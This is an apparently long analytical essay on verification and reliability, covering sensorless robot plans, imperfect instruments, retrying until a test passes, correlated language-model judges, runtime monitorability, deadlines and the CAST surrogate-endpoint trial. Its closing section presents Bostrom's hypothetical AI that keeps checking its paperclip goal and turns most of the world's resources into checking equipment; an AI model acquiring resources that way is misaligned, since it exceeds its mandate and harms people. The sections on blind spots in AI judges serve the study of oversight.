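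This is the best example for the claim, since the generals fail purely for lack of confirmation. But it supports the claim only if the generals require a guarantee. Suppose A sends three messengers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting through, and attacks at dawn whatever happens. B attacks if any of the messengers reaches him. This plan fails only one time in a thousand, when all three messengers fail to get through and A attacks alone. The plan is reliable by most standards, even though A receives no confirmation.

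The result also depends on the generals having made no plan beforehand. Halpern and Moses note that in a system with a clock that everyone can read, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. If the generals had such a clock and had agreed, before they separated, to attack at five, they could do so without messages. This open-loop plan would be reliable because of the earlier agreement and the clock.

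### The carbon copier and the lucky dart

Succeeding reliably differs from succeeding once, and philosophers disagree about whether the difference has anything to do with what the agent knows. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it. According to Kneer's *Success and Knowledge in action*, philosophers have almost universally rejected this view because of a counterexample from Donald Davidson. A man presses hard as he writes on a stack of carbon paper to make ten legible copies. He neither knows nor is confident that he is succeeding, but if the writing is coming through on all ten sheets, he is making ten copies intentionally.

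Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, examines a reply by Michael Thompson and Will Small. Someone making ten copies by writing on a stack of paper would ordinarily check the bottom sheet. If the writing hadn't come through, he would remove the finished copies and write again on the rest. He can know throughout that he is making ten copies, because a blank bottom sheet would only mean that he hadn't finished. If he has only one chance to write on the stack, however, Thompson and Small regard his success as luck, like winning a lottery. On their view, the opportunity to check and try again distinguishes success in the ordinary case from lucky success.

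Kirley objects that a man who makes ten copies at once could do it again under similar conditions, whereas a lottery winner could not. He distinguishes flukes from successes that merely surprise the person who achieves them. In one example, a player picks a number from one to six, rolls a die and wins unless that number comes up. The player has a five in six chance, so winning is no surprise, but it is still luck. In another, a dancer has mastered a difficult move in practice but is so nervous at the recital that she expects to get it wrong. When she gets it right, her skill explains her success. This seems correct about reliability, whatever it implies about intention. How often the copier succeeds depends on how hard he presses and how thick the stack is, and his doubts affect neither.

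Anthony Kenny's requirement that an ability be repeatable supports the same conclusion. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't do it again. Kenny concludes that the player never had the ability to hit it. According to *Adaptive abilities* (2023), most philosophers who write about ability are interested in a notion that includes sufficiently reliable and controlled success. On Romy Jaster's definition, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. This excludes the darts player but includes a copier who always presses hard enough, even if he never looks at the bottom sheet.

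Some goals fail Kenny's test unless the agent can observe something. Kenny notes that he can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack on request, but can't pick a red one on request. If he could see the faces of the cards, he could pick a red one every time. The first request is loose enough that any card satisfies it, but to reliably satisfy the second he has to know which cards are red.

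Kenny's requirement also makes it harder to find out who has an ability. One good set of ten copies could come from a skilled copier or from a man who happened to press hard enough that day. Someone would have to check the bottom sheet on several occasions to tell which.

### Trust in a method

The best reply that defenders of the claim can give to the counterexamples is that an open-loop plan is only as reliable as the mechanism it uses, and people trust a mechanism because someone has checked how it behaves or because a theory predicts it. *A Nonprehensile Method for Reliable Parts Orienting* describes a planner for a device that turns parts between two movable palms, also without sensors. The planner needs to know the part's shape, its centre of mass and an upper limit on friction. If the real friction exceeds that limit, the plan is no longer guaranteed to work. The plan for the bomb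 likewise assumes that one flush always clears the toilet.

Erdmann and Mason ran their tilting programs on a tray attached to an industrial robot and reported that "sometimes the programs work". Without sensors, the robot had the same information after a successful run as after a failed one, so somebody had to look at where the part ended up.

The reply shows that people need checks to have good reason to trust a method, not that the method needs checks to work. *Model-free Sensorless Manipulation*, a thesis on orienting objects without sensors or planning, reports that in some circumstances a long enough sequence of random movements also brings an object close to a single final position. The evidence comes from simulations and experiments with real robots, but the movements would have the same effect if nobody had tested them.

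The original claim was about verifying that an agent has carried out a particular instruction, but the reply is about trusting a method, and the checks that support that trust can all come from other occasions. A factory might inspect 300 parts from a tilting tray and find every one correctly oriented. If the tray failed 1 per cent of the time, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of this happening, so the factory has good evidence that the failure rate is lower. It could then use the tray for thousands more parts without inspecting them. Similarly, lawyers know how earlier wills turned out, even though the people who write wills never find out whether their own provided for their children.

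Evidence from other occasions is useful only if they are similar enough to the present one. The factory's past inspections are weak evidence about a tray that has since worn smooth or parts that arrive covered in oil, so it would have to keep inspecting a sample. An untried method has no earlier results, so trust in it has to rest on theory. That theory must itself be supported by observations, and it may leave out whatever makes the new case different.

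The strongest defensible version of the claim has two parts. First, if a method sometimes fails, and the agent has no repair that is safe to apply even when the method has worked, then the agent can't beat the method's success rate without a signal that distinguishes failure from success while there is still time to act. Second, nobody has good reason to rely on an agent to carry out an instruction unless someone has checked the results of its method, or the theory behind the method, in sufficiently similar cases.

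## What imperfect measuring instruments can confirm

An agent whose method sometimes fails can often do better if it has a signal that separates failure from success, but real instruments separate them imperfectly. The simplest case to analyse is an instrument whose error rates stay the same whatever the agent does, as they more or less do for a thermometer or a laboratory test. (An agent that searches for actions that pass can make errors far more common.)

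### States that give the same signal

A kitchen scale that shows whole grams reads 100 for every weight from 99.5 grams up to just under 100.5. Suppose an agent has to weigh out at least 100 grams of flour. A check that passes at a reading of 100 would wrongly pass 99.6 grams, while a check that requires 101 would wrongly fail 100.2 grams. No rule avoids both errors, because the verdict can depend only on the reading, and both weights read 100. Weighing the flour again doesn't help, since the scale shows 100 again.

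In general, an instrument sorts the possible states into groups that give the same signal. A check based on that signal can be free of errors only if, in every group, either all the states meet the goal or none do. Confirming success is less demanding, because the agent needs only one signal that occurs only in states that meet the goal. A reading of 101 confirms that there are at least 100 grams. But no reading on this scale confirms that the weight is between 100.1 and 100.4 grams. An agent with a precise dispenser might achieve that goal every time, but the scale could never confirm it.

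An agent can sometimes get around a scale's limited resolution by acting. If it adds a half-gram weight to the pan, the scale shows 101 or more exactly when there are at least 100 grams of flour. An agent that can take several readings under different conditions may be able to confirm more than a single reading allows.

### Shrinking the goal

Many instruments have errors that vary within a known limit. LaValle (2020) describes a simple way to avoid false passes when a robot's position sensor may be wrong by up to a certain distance. The planner shrinks the goal region by that distance on every side, and counts the robot as having arrived only if the reading falls inside the smaller region.

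Suppose a robot's goal is to be in a slot 10 millimetres wide, and its position readings are off by at most 1 millimetre. If it accepts only readings from 1 to 9 millimetres, any accepted reading guarantees that it is in the slot. But the check may also fail when the robot is in the slot. At 1.5 millimetres, for example, it may get a reading of 0.5. It is sure to pass only between 2 and 8 millimetres.

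A slot must therefore be at least 2 millimetres wide for any reading to confirm arrival, and at least 4 millimetres wide to contain a position that always passes. If it is narrower than 2 millimetres, the shrunken goal disappears, although the robot can still enter the slot. LaValle notes that this method may find no plan when the error is large, even if one exists. The method considers each position reading by itself, so it misses cases like the peg in the shallow hole, where the robot's starting point rules out the rim.

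Factories and laboratories face the same choice when they inspect products, except that their measurement errors usually have no firm limit. The guide to conformity assessment from ISO/IEC (2012), two international standards bodies, describes setting acceptance limits to balance the risk of accepting bad items (consumer's risk) against the risk of rejecting good ones (producer's risk). Suppose bolts may be at most 10 millimetres thick, and a gauge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 millimetres. If bolts slightly above and below the limit are about equally common, a bolt that reads 10.00 has an even chance of being too thick. If the inspector accepts readings only up to 9.96, a bolt at that cutoff has only about a 2 per cent chance of being too thick, and bolts with lower readings have less.

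### Retrying until the check passes

Many checks return only pass or fail. Suppose an agent has to deliver a batch of seed potatoes free of a certain virus. A heat treatment clears a batch one time in five. A laboratory test passes 95 per cent of clean batches and 10 per cent of infected ones. The agent discards any batch that fails, treats a new one, and delivers the first that passes.

Of every 100 treated batches, 20 are clean and 19 of those pass. The other 80 are infected and 8 of those pass. So 27 batches pass, and the probability that any one of them is clean is 19/27, or about 70 per cent. The table shows what happens if the agent is allowed to treat more batches.

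| Batches the agent may treat | Delivers a clean batch | Delivers an infected batch | Delivers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 18.1% | 38.9% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 28.4% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 70.2% | 29.6% | 0.2% |

Retrying makes the agent more likely to deliver something, but it raises the chances of a clean delivery and an infected one in the same proportion. The twentieth batch went through the same treatment and test as the first, so passing is no stronger evidence that it is clean.

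To see this in general, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, t the chance that a success passes, and f the chance that a failure passes. Write a = pt for the chance that an attempt succeeds and passes, and s = pt + (1 − p)f for the chance that it passes at all. For the agent to finish with a true success on attempt n, the first n − 1 attempts must fail the check, and the next must succeed and pass. The probability of this is (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹a. Adding up these probabilities for N attempts gives

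chance of true success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Iyengar (2026) derives this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and calls a/s the precision ceiling. The first factor is the chance that a pass is genuine, and it doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

The same result is easier to use as odds. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states that a pass multiplies the odds of success by t/f. The treatment gives odds of 1 to 4, and a pass multiplies them by 9.5, giving 19 to 8. If f is zero, a pass always means success, and false fails only lead to extra attempts. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to this.

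The formula also shows why a test that is good enough for a common success may be useless for a rare one. If the treatment worked one time in a hundred, a batch that passed the same test would have only a 9 per cent chance of being clean. To raise that chance back to 70 per cent, the test could pass no more than about 0.4 per cent of infected batches. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that look for new knowledge, calls this a "contamination trap". As a system uses up the easier discoveries, fewer of its new proposals are valid, so it can tolerate fewer false passes.

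To show that a test is this good, we would have to run it on about 750 infected batches and see it reject every one, by the same reasoning as with the factory's 300 inspected parts.

### The ceiling in AI systems

Recent research on this ceiling builds on work by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024). In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, they examined whether a weak language model (an AI system trained on text) could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed a set of tests. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in a collection of short programming exercises. They checked the programs with the collection's original tests and used a much larger set to determine which were correct. One program, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained no decimals,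 but failed the larger set.

A weak model can't catch up with a strong model by retrying if its passing programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that in many cases the weak model couldn't catch up, even with unlimited attempts.

They also found that passes became less trustworthy as the number of attempts grew, even though one attempt doesn't affect the next, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts produce a correct program 80 per cent of the time on half the tasks and 2 per cent of the time on the rest, and the check has the same error rates as the potato test. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 87 per cent of the time. One that passes only on the fifth is correct 18 per cent of the time, because nearly all the tasks remaining by then are hard ones.

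The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a false pass does. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong program as four times as bad as a correct one was good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When they counted a wrong program as bad enough, the best number was zero. For the potato grower, it is zero when an infected batch does more than 19/8 times as much harm as a clean one does good.

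A test's false-pass rate, the share of wrong work that it passes, depends on what produced the work as well as on the test, so evaluators have to measure it again when either changes. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass, with rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for an early small model to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models are more often wrong. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but its wrong programs are closer to being right.

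Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) report more encouraging results in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, with sustained improvements from having a model produce many answers and check them itself. This is compatible with the ceiling, since more attempts help as long as the system is well below it. A system can also score all its answers and choose the best instead of accepting any that pass. Its accuracy then depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct. In Iyengar's data, this method reached 86 to 93 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against about 81 per cent for pass-or-fail judging. On graduate-level science questions it reached only about 43 per cent, worse than a single pass-or-fail judgement.

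### Independent and correlated checks

Suppose the potato grower sends each batch to a second laboratory with the same error rates, and delivers it only if both tests pass. If the two laboratories' errors are independent, 18.05 clean batches and 0.8 infected ones pass both tests out of every 100. A batch that passes both is about 96 per cent likely to be clean, because the second test multiplies the odds by 9.5 again. The average number of batches the grower has to treat rises from 3.7 to 5.3, according to a formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

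Now suppose that the infected batches that pass all carry a variant of the virus that the test can't detect. If the second laboratory uses the same test and gets the same results, the probability of a clean delivery stays at 70 per cent after a second pass. If both laboratories miss the variant but reject clean batches independently, 18.05 clean batches and 8 infected ones pass both tests, and the probability falls slightly to 69 per cent.

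Aksu proves more generally that however many checks an agent combines, if they all use the same evidence, they can't support a better decision than the best one based directly on that evidence. The agent and its checker can also share a mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI for research in economic theory, warns that if the model that proposes a proof and the model that checks it both accept a flawed lemma, the error would go undetected.

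Most checks fall somewhere between full independence and a completely shared blind spot. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, a common measure of their combined evidence is

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much as theirs does. It can't exceed 1/r, however many judges there are.

Several groups have used this measure on panels of language models that judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers models that check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses.

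| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, smaller models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's judges were individually right about 68 per cent of the time. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, but would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with the less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

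It isn't clear how to choose judges that fail differently. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which favours mixing families. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small ones, so adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges. But extra independence is of limited use if the added judges are often wrong, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies.

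### When more checking lowers accuracy

Taking a majority vote of several judges strengthens whatever most of them already believe. This helps with a correct answer that most judges accept, and hurts with a wrong answer that most judges accept. Iyengar gives the exact condition for the net effect on the ceiling. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that one judge accepts a correct and a wrong answer, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the same chances for a majority of k judges. Using k judges lowers the ceiling exactly when

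Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting increases false passes by a larger factor than true passes.

In one of his examples, 40 per cent of answers are correct. Every judge accepts the same nine in ten correct answers and rejects the rest, so voting doesn't change which correct answers are accepted. Of the wrong answers, 60 per cent are persuasive, and each judge has a 75 per cent chance of accepting one of these and a 5 per cent chance of accepting one of the others. A single judge therefore accepts 47 per cent of wrong answers on average, while a very large panel accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the others, or 60 per cent. This lowers the ceiling from 56 to 50 per cent. If the wrong answers stayed the same but each judge had a 60 per cent chance of accepting any correct answer, a very large panel would accept every correct answer, and the ceiling would rise from 46 to 53 per cent.

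Real judges show both patterns. On the mathematics problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one judgement to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 per cent and of correct answers by only 3 per cent, and barely changed the share of problems solved. On the science questions, nine judgements cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share solved rose by up to 4.8 percentage points.

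False fails can also make checking counterproductive, particularly when the agent can't try again. Iyengar describes a software agent that solved 32.5 per cent of its tasks with one attempt each. When a model screened its work at a moderate threshold, the agent submitted correct solutions to only 25.1 per cent, because the screening rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no others to submit. An instructor who prefers no solution to a wrong one might still want the screening. A strict threshold makes more sense when the agent has more attempts, since another attempt can make up for a false fail. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of such methods depends on how the true-pass and false-pass rates change together as the threshold moves.

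Retrying can also do harm when an agent replaces every answer that fails a check and keeps the replacement unchecked, because the second attempt may spoil a right answer as well as correct a wrong one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) considers how accurate the check must be for retrying to help. If retrying corrects a share R of the wrong answers and spoils a share D of the right ones, it raises accuracy only when more than D/(R + D) of the rejected answers are wrong. With R at 10 per cent and D at 60 per cent, that threshold is 86 per cent. In the paper's experiment on 1,319 questions, the best policy raised accuracy from 27.8 to 29.0 per cent, a gain that may have been due to chance.

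Checking partial solutions carries a similar risk. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports on systems that use a check to decide which lines of reasoning to continue. These systems beat plain repeated attempts when they explored few lines, but eventually did worse as the number grew, because the check misranked some candidates and discarded valid lines.

### Random error and validity

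Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so an agent can reduce it by measuring repeatedly. Repetition can't improve validity, which is whether the instrument measures the right thing.

Suppose the heat treatment suppresses the virus for only a few weeks, and the laboratory tests the potatoes after a few days. The test may accurately measure how much virus is present that day. More tests on the same day would make the laboratory more certain of that amount, but they wouldn't show whether the plants will stay healthy all season, which is what the grower wants.

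Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, analyses a check that involves chance but accepts any given item either at least two-thirds of the time or at most one-third of the time. Items of the first kind meet the check's own standard. Lu proves that if an agent runs the check N times independently and takes the majority verdict, the verdict departs from this standard with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 1 per cent after 83 runs. Repetition doesn't change which items meet the standard, so an item that meets it but fails the task will pass more consistently. Lu concludes that repeated agreement doesn't justify trusting a judge, and that someone has to establish separately that its standard matches the task.

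A stronger check may only move the blind spot. According to *Grading the Graders* (2026), a check can't detect its own blind spot, and more data doesn't remove it. Replacing a test on examples with a formal proof moves the blind spot to the statement of the theorem. The proof checker can confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

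Some goals may have no single right quantity to measure. ISO/IEC restricts its procedures to properties defined in enough detail to have an essentially unique true value, such as the length of a gauge block. "Healthy potatoes" and "safe to drink" are too vague to have such a value.

Validity also affects the error rates, because people measure them against some reference. If the laboratory had used another test on the same day to decide which batches were clean, its 95 and 10 per cent would describe how well the two tests agree about that day. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them. To find the false-pass rate for the goal itself, the grower would have to plant some of the treated batches, including ones that passed, and see which are still free of the virus at the end of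 the season.

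## How deadlines limit what can be confirmed

The potato grower has to choose which batches to deliver months before the end of the season, when the plants will show whether the treatment lasted. An instruction like this one has two deadlines, one for the outcome and one for the evidence. The water in the tank has to be free of harmful bacteria at noon, but whether anybody has to know this at noon depends on when people will drink the water.

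The instructor can wait for a 24-hour culture if people won't drink the water until two days later. If they drink it at noon, the culture is useful only if someone took the sample by noon the day before, and the result would miss any contamination since then. Sealing the tank after sampling would make yesterday's result good evidence about today's water, but an agent that receives its instruction at nine has no time to take a sample and wait for the result.

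### What a finite observation can settle

Waiting longer would solve the problem with the culture, but some goals can't be confirmed however long the agent waits. Computer scientists have studied such goals because many programs, like those that operate networks, are meant never to stop. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) represent a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that have it. An observer sees only a finite beginning of a run.

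A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. If a run σ violates a safety property P, there is a moment at which the violation becomes irremediable:

if σ is not in P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any infinite continuation. A liveness property states that something good happens eventually. It is never too late for the good thing, so every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

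for every α there is a β such that αβ is in P.

"The chlorine never falls below half a milligram" is a safety property, because falling below that level even once violates it permanently. "The laboratory eventually replies" is a liveness property, which cannot be refuted by waiting, however long, because the laboratory could still reply.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P combines a safety property and a liveness property. The runs that no finite observation would show to violate P form the safety property. Some of these runs may still violate P, and the liveness property excludes exactly those. For example, "keep the water chlorinated until the repair is finished" combines "the chlorine doesn't run out before the repair is finished" with "the repair is finished eventually". An observer can catch the chlorine running out too early, but can never rule out that the repair will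 still be finished later.

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) consider confirmation as well as refutation. They call a finite beginning definitive for a property if every possible continuation has the property. For "eventually p", where p is some observable event, any beginning that contains p is definitive. An observer can therefore confirm "eventually p" but never refute it. A single failure refutes "always p", but no run of successes can confirm it, because a failure could still follow.

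No finite record can confirm or refute "p again and again forever", because p may then happen at every later step or never again. The same is true of a common requirement in computing, that every request eventually receives a grant. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* that a later request without a grant could overturn a favourable verdict, and a later grant could overturn an unfavourable one.

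Researchers in runtime verification, the study of programs that watch other programs as they run, call a property monitorable if watching can show whether it holds, though definitions vary. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, requires that a definite verdict remain possible whatever the observer has seen so far. "Either p happens at the next step, or p happens again and again forever" fails this requirement. The observer can confirm the property if p happens at the next step, but otherwise will never reach a verdict.

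These limits assume that the observer knows nothing about how the system works. In one of Bollig's examples, a system produces either one error or one recovery signal, and after that only routine events. An observer who knows this and sees the recovery signal can confirm that no error will ever occur, which is normally impossible to confirm. Amara and colleagues note that algorithms can check a model of the program against the requirement about requests and grants before the program runs. A program can therefore meet the requirement reliably, and its designers can have good reason to expect this, even though no observation of a run could confirm it.

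### What a deadline changes

With a deadline, an observer can determine in a finite time whether each of these goals was achieved, if it can see whether p holds at every moment until then. But adding a deadline changes each goal.

| Goal without a deadline | Can be confirmed? | Can be refuted? | Version settled by noon | How the goal has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p happens eventually | Yes | No | p happens by noon | Stricter |
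| p always holds | No | Yes | p holds until noon | Looser |
| p happens again and again forever | No | No | p happens in every ten-minute period until noon | Stricter before noon, looser after |

Henzinger (1992) observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that "something good will happen soon", with a fixed time limit, behaves much like a safety property. If every request must receive a grant within five seconds, a system that has left a request waiting for six has violated the requirement, whatever it does later. An observer still can't confirm that the system will always respond in time, because new requests may keep arriving. To confirm it, the observer would need a limit on the observation period as well as on each response time.

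When a requirement has a time limit, the passage of time without an event can also confirm that it was met. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a requirement that event a happen within the first 10 units of time and event b not happen within the first 20. Suppose a happens at time 3. At time 13 the observer can't yet tell whether the requirement will be met, because b could still happen too early. If b hasn't happened by time 22, the requirement is met. Grosen and colleagues suggest that monitoring a rule of this kind might have saved lives in the case of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-rays and electrons.

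Adding a deadline can turn a guaranteed success into a possible failure. The tree-felling agent with a sensor will eventually succeed, but it can't be sure of doing so by noon, because it doesn't know the maximum number of chops needed. Bollig describes a similar system in which every error eventually reveals itself, but there is no upper limit on the delay.

An instructor who wants a tree to come down eventually might set a noon deadline only to have something to check. If the tree falls at one o'clock, the result is a false fail. The opposite error occurs when an instructor wants water to always be safe but checks it only until noon. If the water becomes contaminated at one o'clock, the result is a false pass.

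### Checking and acting compete for time

A deadline also limits how often an agent can try. Suppose an agent has 60 minutes, each attempt takes 8 minutes and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and the agent checks each attempt before deciding whether to make another. Assume for now that the check is never wrong. With a 2-minute check, each round takes 10 minutes, so the agent can make six attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95 per cent. With a 12-minute check, the agent can make only three attempts, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent.

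The faster check can therefore be better even if it is less accurate. If the faster check wrongly passed one failed attempt in ten, the agent would succeed 85 per cent of the time but report a false success 13 per cent of the time. The slow check never leads to a false success, so an instructor for whom false successes are harmful might still prefer it.

If repeating a successful attempt does no harm, as with flushing a clear toilet, the agent might do best not to check. It could make seven attempts in 56 minutes and have a 97 per cent chance of success, though it wouldn't know whether it had succeeded. Repeating without checking wouldn't work if a second attempt could undo the first, as with flipping a lock.

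It also matters whether the check occupies the agent or only delays the result. If two assistants take turns performing the 12-minute checks while the agent works on new items, the agent can finish six attempts by minute 48 and have all the results by minute 60. This brings its chance of success back to 95 per cent. A laboratory culture delays the result without occupying anyone, because nobody has to watch the incubator.

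The two deadlines also give different probabilities. Suppose the agent has to do the 12-minute checks itself and has only 50 minutes. It can finish a third attempt at minute 48 but can't check it in time. The chance that it has succeeded by the deadline is still 78 per cent, but the chance that it has succeeded and knows it is only 64 per cent.

### A clock as a sensor

Sometimes an agent can check its progress without spending extra time, by looking at a clock. Erdmann considers a robot whose position sensor is useless but which starts from a known point and moves at exactly the commanded velocity. It can work out how far it has gone, and therefore when it has entered the goal, only from the elapsed time.

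The method still works if the speed varies within known limits. Suppose the robot moves in a straight line at 9 to 11 centimetres per second, and the goal is a strip from 90 to 132 centimetres away. After 10 seconds the robot has gone between 90 and 110 centimetres, and after 12 seconds between 108 and 132. If it stops at any time from 10 to 12 seconds, it must be in the goal.

In general, if the goal extends from distance a to distance b, and the speed is between v and V, the robot can be sure of being in the goal at time t when

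a/v ≤ t ≤ b/V.

Such a time exists only if b/a is at least V/v. Here V/v is about 1.22, so the robot can't use the clock to confirm that it is in a strip from 90 to 100 centimetres away. It could confirm that it is in a strip of the same width from 45 to 55 centimetres away by stopping after exactly 5 seconds. The uncertainty grows with distance, so a more distant strip has to be wider.

If a wall at the far side of the goal stops the robot, only its lowest possible speed matters, and any time after 10 seconds will do. The thirty-minute wait for the chlorine works the same way. Dead bacteria stay dead, so the agent only needs to know how slowly the chlorine might work.

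A clock measures only time, so the rest of the verdict depends on the assumed limits. If the robot's wheels slip, or the water is so cloudy that the chlorine works more slowly than expected, the clock will run as usual and the check will pass when it should not.

Erdmann defines backprojections, the regions from which a motion is sure to reach the goal, without taking time into account. He also points out that a planner that relies on them therefore can't solve tasks in which the robot has to keep track of time.

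### Outcomes that arrive too late

In medicine, the outcome that matters may come months or years after the doctor has chosen a treatment. Doctors then often rely on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for it. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested one such measurement.

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. Several drugs suppress these extra beats, and a portable recorder can show whether a drug is suppressing them long before anyone could know whether it prevents deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) states the hypothesis that suppressing the beats would improve survival.

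A pilot study had compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. According to the registry record reproduced in Veeva's *cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial cast*, the study was too small to determine whether any of the drugs affected mortality. As a rough estimate, if the five groups were equal in size and patients had died at the rates later seen in the main trial, about three of 100 patients on placebo would have died, compared with eight of 100 on a harmful drug. Chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

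The main trial began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers patients with at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient to check whether one of them suppressed the beats. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and found a drug that passed this check for 1,727 of them. They randomly assigned only these patients to receive either the active drug or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which.

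After an average of ten months, the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, were as follows.

| | Active drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. They continued with the third drug, moricizine, and changed the protocol to try to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

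### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call a result like this a surrogate paradox. Patients with fewer premature beats are less likely to die, and the drug reduces premature beats, yet patients who take the drug are more likely to die. All three facts can be true because the first is about patients whose hearts are working differently, while the other two are about the effects of giving the drug.

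A damaged heart might cause both the extra beats and the deaths. Removing the beats would then leave the danger in place, which would make the drug useless but not harmful. To raise mortality, the drug must also do something else, such as cause a more dangerous arrhythmia. As a rough estimate from the figures, the drugs must have killed about 5 per cent of patients in other ways if suppressing the beats had no benefit, and nearly 8 per cent if suppressing them prevented every death that would have occurred on placebo.

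A drug can also produce the paradox by helping some people and harming others. It might suppress harmless beats in most patients, which improves the average reading, but cause dangerous ones in a few. CAST's design makes this explanation less likely, because the investigators randomised only patients whose beats a drug had already suppressed. However, the recordings showed only that the drugs suppressed these beats at first.

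Investigators can find out whether a surrogate is trustworthy only by using the treatment to change it and then waiting for the outcome, so more frequent or more accurate heart recordings would not have revealed the problem. The result comes too late to help the first patients, and even then nobody can tell whether the treatment saved a particular survivor. But it can give doctors good reason to use or avoid a drug for later patients. As with the factory's tilting tray, the evidence about the method comes from other occasions.

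### An agent that never stops checking

In runtime verification, a verdict is permanent. Once an observer has seen p, "eventually p" is settled, because the theory assumes that the observer's record of events is correct. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, presents his example of an agent that doesn't make this assumption. An AI system has the single goal of making ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become more certain that there really are ten. Since it has no other goal, more checking is always better than stopping, and it might eventually turn most of the world's resources into equipment for checking.

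The argument needs three assumptions: the agent maximises the probability of its goal, it never becomes completely certain, and checking costs it nothing that it cares about. Suppose it starts with a probability e of having made a mistake, and each check catches a share c of any remaining mistakes in time to correct them. The nth check then raises the probability of success by

ec(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

With e at 1 per cent and c at 90 per cent, the first check adds 0.9 percentage points, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, so the agent never has a reason to stop checking.

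One proposed answer is to penalize the agent for each check. If each penalty is equivalent to a 0.01-point drop in its chance of success, the agent stops after two checks. If the penalty is a million times smaller, it stops after eight. So even a tiny penalty works in this example, and its exact size hardly matters. Most people already face such a penalty, because checking takes time they could spend on other things.

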